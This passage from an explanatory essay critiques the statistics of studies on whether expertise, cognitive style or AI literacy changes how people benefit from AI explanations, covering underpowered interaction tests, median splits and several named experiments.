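Gelman considers it reasonable to assume by default that an interaction is half the size of the average effect. An experiment with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect such an interaction. If the estimated interaction reaches significance, it will on average be more than three times its true size. In the table's last row, a true difference of 1 point would typically be estimated at more than 3 points if it reached significance.

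*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. Its simulations suggest that a mixed design, such as having novices and experts each work both with and without heat maps, raises power by 75%, but this brings back the problem of carryover between conditions.

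### Two misleading shortcuts

One shortcut is to test the explanation effect separately in each kind of person, which again compares p-values instead of effects. Suppose 780 doctors take part, half of them novices, and the results match the last row of the table. The novices' gain of 2.5 points is significant (p = 0.01) and the experts' gain of 1.5 points is not (p = 0.14). But the two gains differ by only 1 point, with a standard error of 1.4, so the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.48). It would therefore be a mistake to report that heat maps help novices but not experts. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many underpowered studies seem to find interactions.

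The other shortcut is the median split, which divides people into "high" and "low" groups at the middle score. It groups a doctor just above the median with the best doctor in the trial and separates her from someone who scored one point lower. If the scores have a bell-shaped distribution, this loses about as much information as discarding a third of the participants. The cut-off also depends on who took part, so the same doctor could be "high" in one study and "low" in another. If researchers try a split only after the original analysis has failed, they also increase the chance of a false positive.

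It is better to use the whole score:

accuracy = intercept + a × XAI + b × expertise + c × XAI × expertise

Here XAI is 1 for doctors with heat maps and 0 for the rest. The coefficient b measures how well expertise predicts accuracy without heat maps. The coefficient c measures how much the effect of the heat maps changes with each extra point of expertise, so only c shows whether expertise moderates that effect.

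### Journalists and crowdworkers

Schmitt and colleagues compared experts with laypeople in an experiment on disinformation. They recruited 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Participants judged eight news items, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right about six of them. One group saw only the AI's rating of how truthful each item was. A second also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw the rating with a written explanation.

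| | Crowdworkers | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73% | 88% |
| With the AI, all versions | 82% | 89% |

The crowdworkers' improvement was significant, but the journalists' was not. These results cover AI assistance both with and without explanations. To examine the effect of explanations, Schmitt and colleagues compared journalists with crowdworkers in each version. The journalists' lead was significant with highlights (p = 0.02), but not with the rating alone (p = 0.06) or with written explanations (p = 0.32). They conclude that written explanations helped the crowdworkers almost match the journalists but did not help the journalists.

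The crowdworkers may well have gained, but this pattern of p-values is weak evidence that they gained more than the journalists. The lead wasn't significant without explanations either, and the main text reports no test of whether the effect of explanations differed between crowdworkers and journalists.

The claim about journalists is weaker still. Only eight journalists saw the rating alone and ten saw written explanations. A comparison of that size has 80% power only for a standardized mean difference (SMD) of about 1.3 or more. On eight equally hard items, chance alone would give journalists' scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the explanation would have to add roughly 15 points to produce an SMD that large. Journalists already got 89% right, so even a perfect explanation could add at most 11 points, too few for the experiment to detect reliably.

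If journalists really gained less, expertise might not be the direct cause. They were already much more accurate than the AI, so it could do little to improve their judgments. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment were experts too, and heat maps helped them. Journalists may also differ from crowdworkers in age, motivation and other respects, and researchers can't randomly assign professions to rule out these differences.

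Written explanations helped the crowdworkers but also raised their trust in the AI, and they followed its two wrong ratings more than the journalists did. The explanations were unusually good. People had written them, drawing on fact-checking websites, to imitate what a future system might produce, so they could include outside facts about the story as well as reasons for the AI's rating. Those facts may be what helped, since the 208 crowdworkers in a later fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), overwhelmingly named evidence as the most useful information they had.

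### Birdwatchers with words or pictures

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, tested whether expertise and cognitive style change how people respond to faulty explanations. Most of their 136 participants were recruited for some knowledge of birds or nature. Participants took a quiz on six birds and then identified 12 more, each time answering alone before seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. A random half got a written description of the bird's features, and the rest got the three most similar pictures from the AI's training data.

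Each participant saw three birds for every combination of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI named, even if the AI named the wrong one. A questionnaire at the end measured how verbal and how visual each participant's thinking was.

The researchers used the quiz scores to sort people into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Expertise changed how much a correct explanation helped people switch from a wrong answer to right advice (p = 0.001). Non-experts made this switch 26 percentage points more often when the explanation was correct with pictures, but only 3 points more often with written descriptions.

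Experts were vulnerable to wrong advice with a convincing explanation. When they had the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the explanation's pictures didn't fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if the pictures did fit. Similar pictures thus seem to pose a danger to experts, as they did to laypeople in the bee experiment.

In the main result for cognitive style, more verbal people did better in a team with written explanations, while less verbal people did better with pictures (p = 0.044). This was one of six hypotheses about cognitive style, and the result would not be significant after a Šidák correction, which would require p below about 0.009. Incorrect descriptions also reduced accuracy most among verbal people, from 63.5% to 51.0%. Those percentages are consistent with a group of only 16 people, for whom the fall amounts to 12 answers.

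Participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, which adds some doubt. Those who had just found written descriptions helpful might have described themselves as more verbal, which would produce the same result without any effect of cognitive style. Participants got no feedback on their answers, so this may not have happened much, but giving the questionnaire first would have ruled it out. The experiment also had no group that got the AI's advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

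### Does knowing about AI help?

Recent evidence on the effect of AI knowledge is inconsistent. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, a list of the most important features improved understanding, but mainly for managers who rated their own AI literacy as high. Counterfactuals and explanations of the AI's criteria had no effect on understanding or made it worse, particularly for people with low or medium AI literacy.

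*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested written explanations of the graphics that XAI tools produce. People who used AI often gained more trust from the explanations than people who rarely used it (p = 0.002). But people who often used XAI tools gained less in self-rated understanding (p = 0.01), perhaps because they could already read the graphics. More experience with AI can therefore go with larger or smaller gains, depending on the kind of experience and the outcome measured.

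Khadar and colleagues looked for effects of age, gender, education, personality and AI experience. Participants predicted eight people's incomes alone, then again with an AI and its explanations. The researchers found almost no effects with simple linear models, but several significant ones with more flexible models that allow curved relationships. In one of these, neuroticism and hours of AI experience jointly predicted changes in trust. They suggest that earlier research missed such effects because it assumed linear relationships.

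That is possible, but these models tested many combinations of characteristics on five outcomes, and a flexible curve can easily fit noise. The results are best treated as hypotheses to test in a new sample. Everyone also saw the AI's advice and its explanations together, so even a real effect might come from the advice rather than the explanations.

A real interaction can also be too small to matter. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), a survey of how students use language models, found two significant interactions with AI literacy, but each explained less than 1% of the variation in students' answers.

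### Choosing an explanation for each person

Franklin's proposed recommender system would predict which explanation each expert prefers. Experts' preferences may differ. He cites research in which people with a background in AI got more use out of numerical explanations than others did, and points out that some users want to perform better now while others want to learn. But a preferred explanation isn't necessarily an effective one. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people making decisions gave higher trust ratings to the explanation that left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

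Finding a moderator isn't enough to justify tailoring either. If heat maps add 3 points for novices and 1 for experts, the hospital should simply give them to everyone. Tailoring improves accuracy only if different people do best with different explanations, as in this invented example:

| | Heat map | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 77% | 79% |
| Experts | 83% | 81% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

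Giving each doctor the explanation that works better for her would raise the average to 81%, a gain of 1 point. If the recommender picked the better explanation only three-quarters of the time, the gain would fall to half a point.

A trial should compare tailored explanations with the best single explanation, using doctors whose data did not help to build the recommender. Comparing tailored explanations with none would credit the recommender with benefits that any explanation might provide. Detecting a 1-point gain would again take about 1,570 doctors in each group. A smaller trial is enough if the hospital would otherwise give everyone heat maps. Experts would then get heat maps with or without tailoring, so researchers need to randomise only the novices. Detecting the 2-point difference among novices takes about 390 per group.

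A system could also adapt to what a person is thinking at the moment instead of to a fixed trait. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests whether explanations supporting the AI's answer work better when people see them only when their trust is low, rather than every time. This is the right comparison because the alternative to adapting is a fixed explanation for everyone. A doctor's trust can change from one x-ray to the next, so such a system would have to keep measuring it, and asking the doctor about it would take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.
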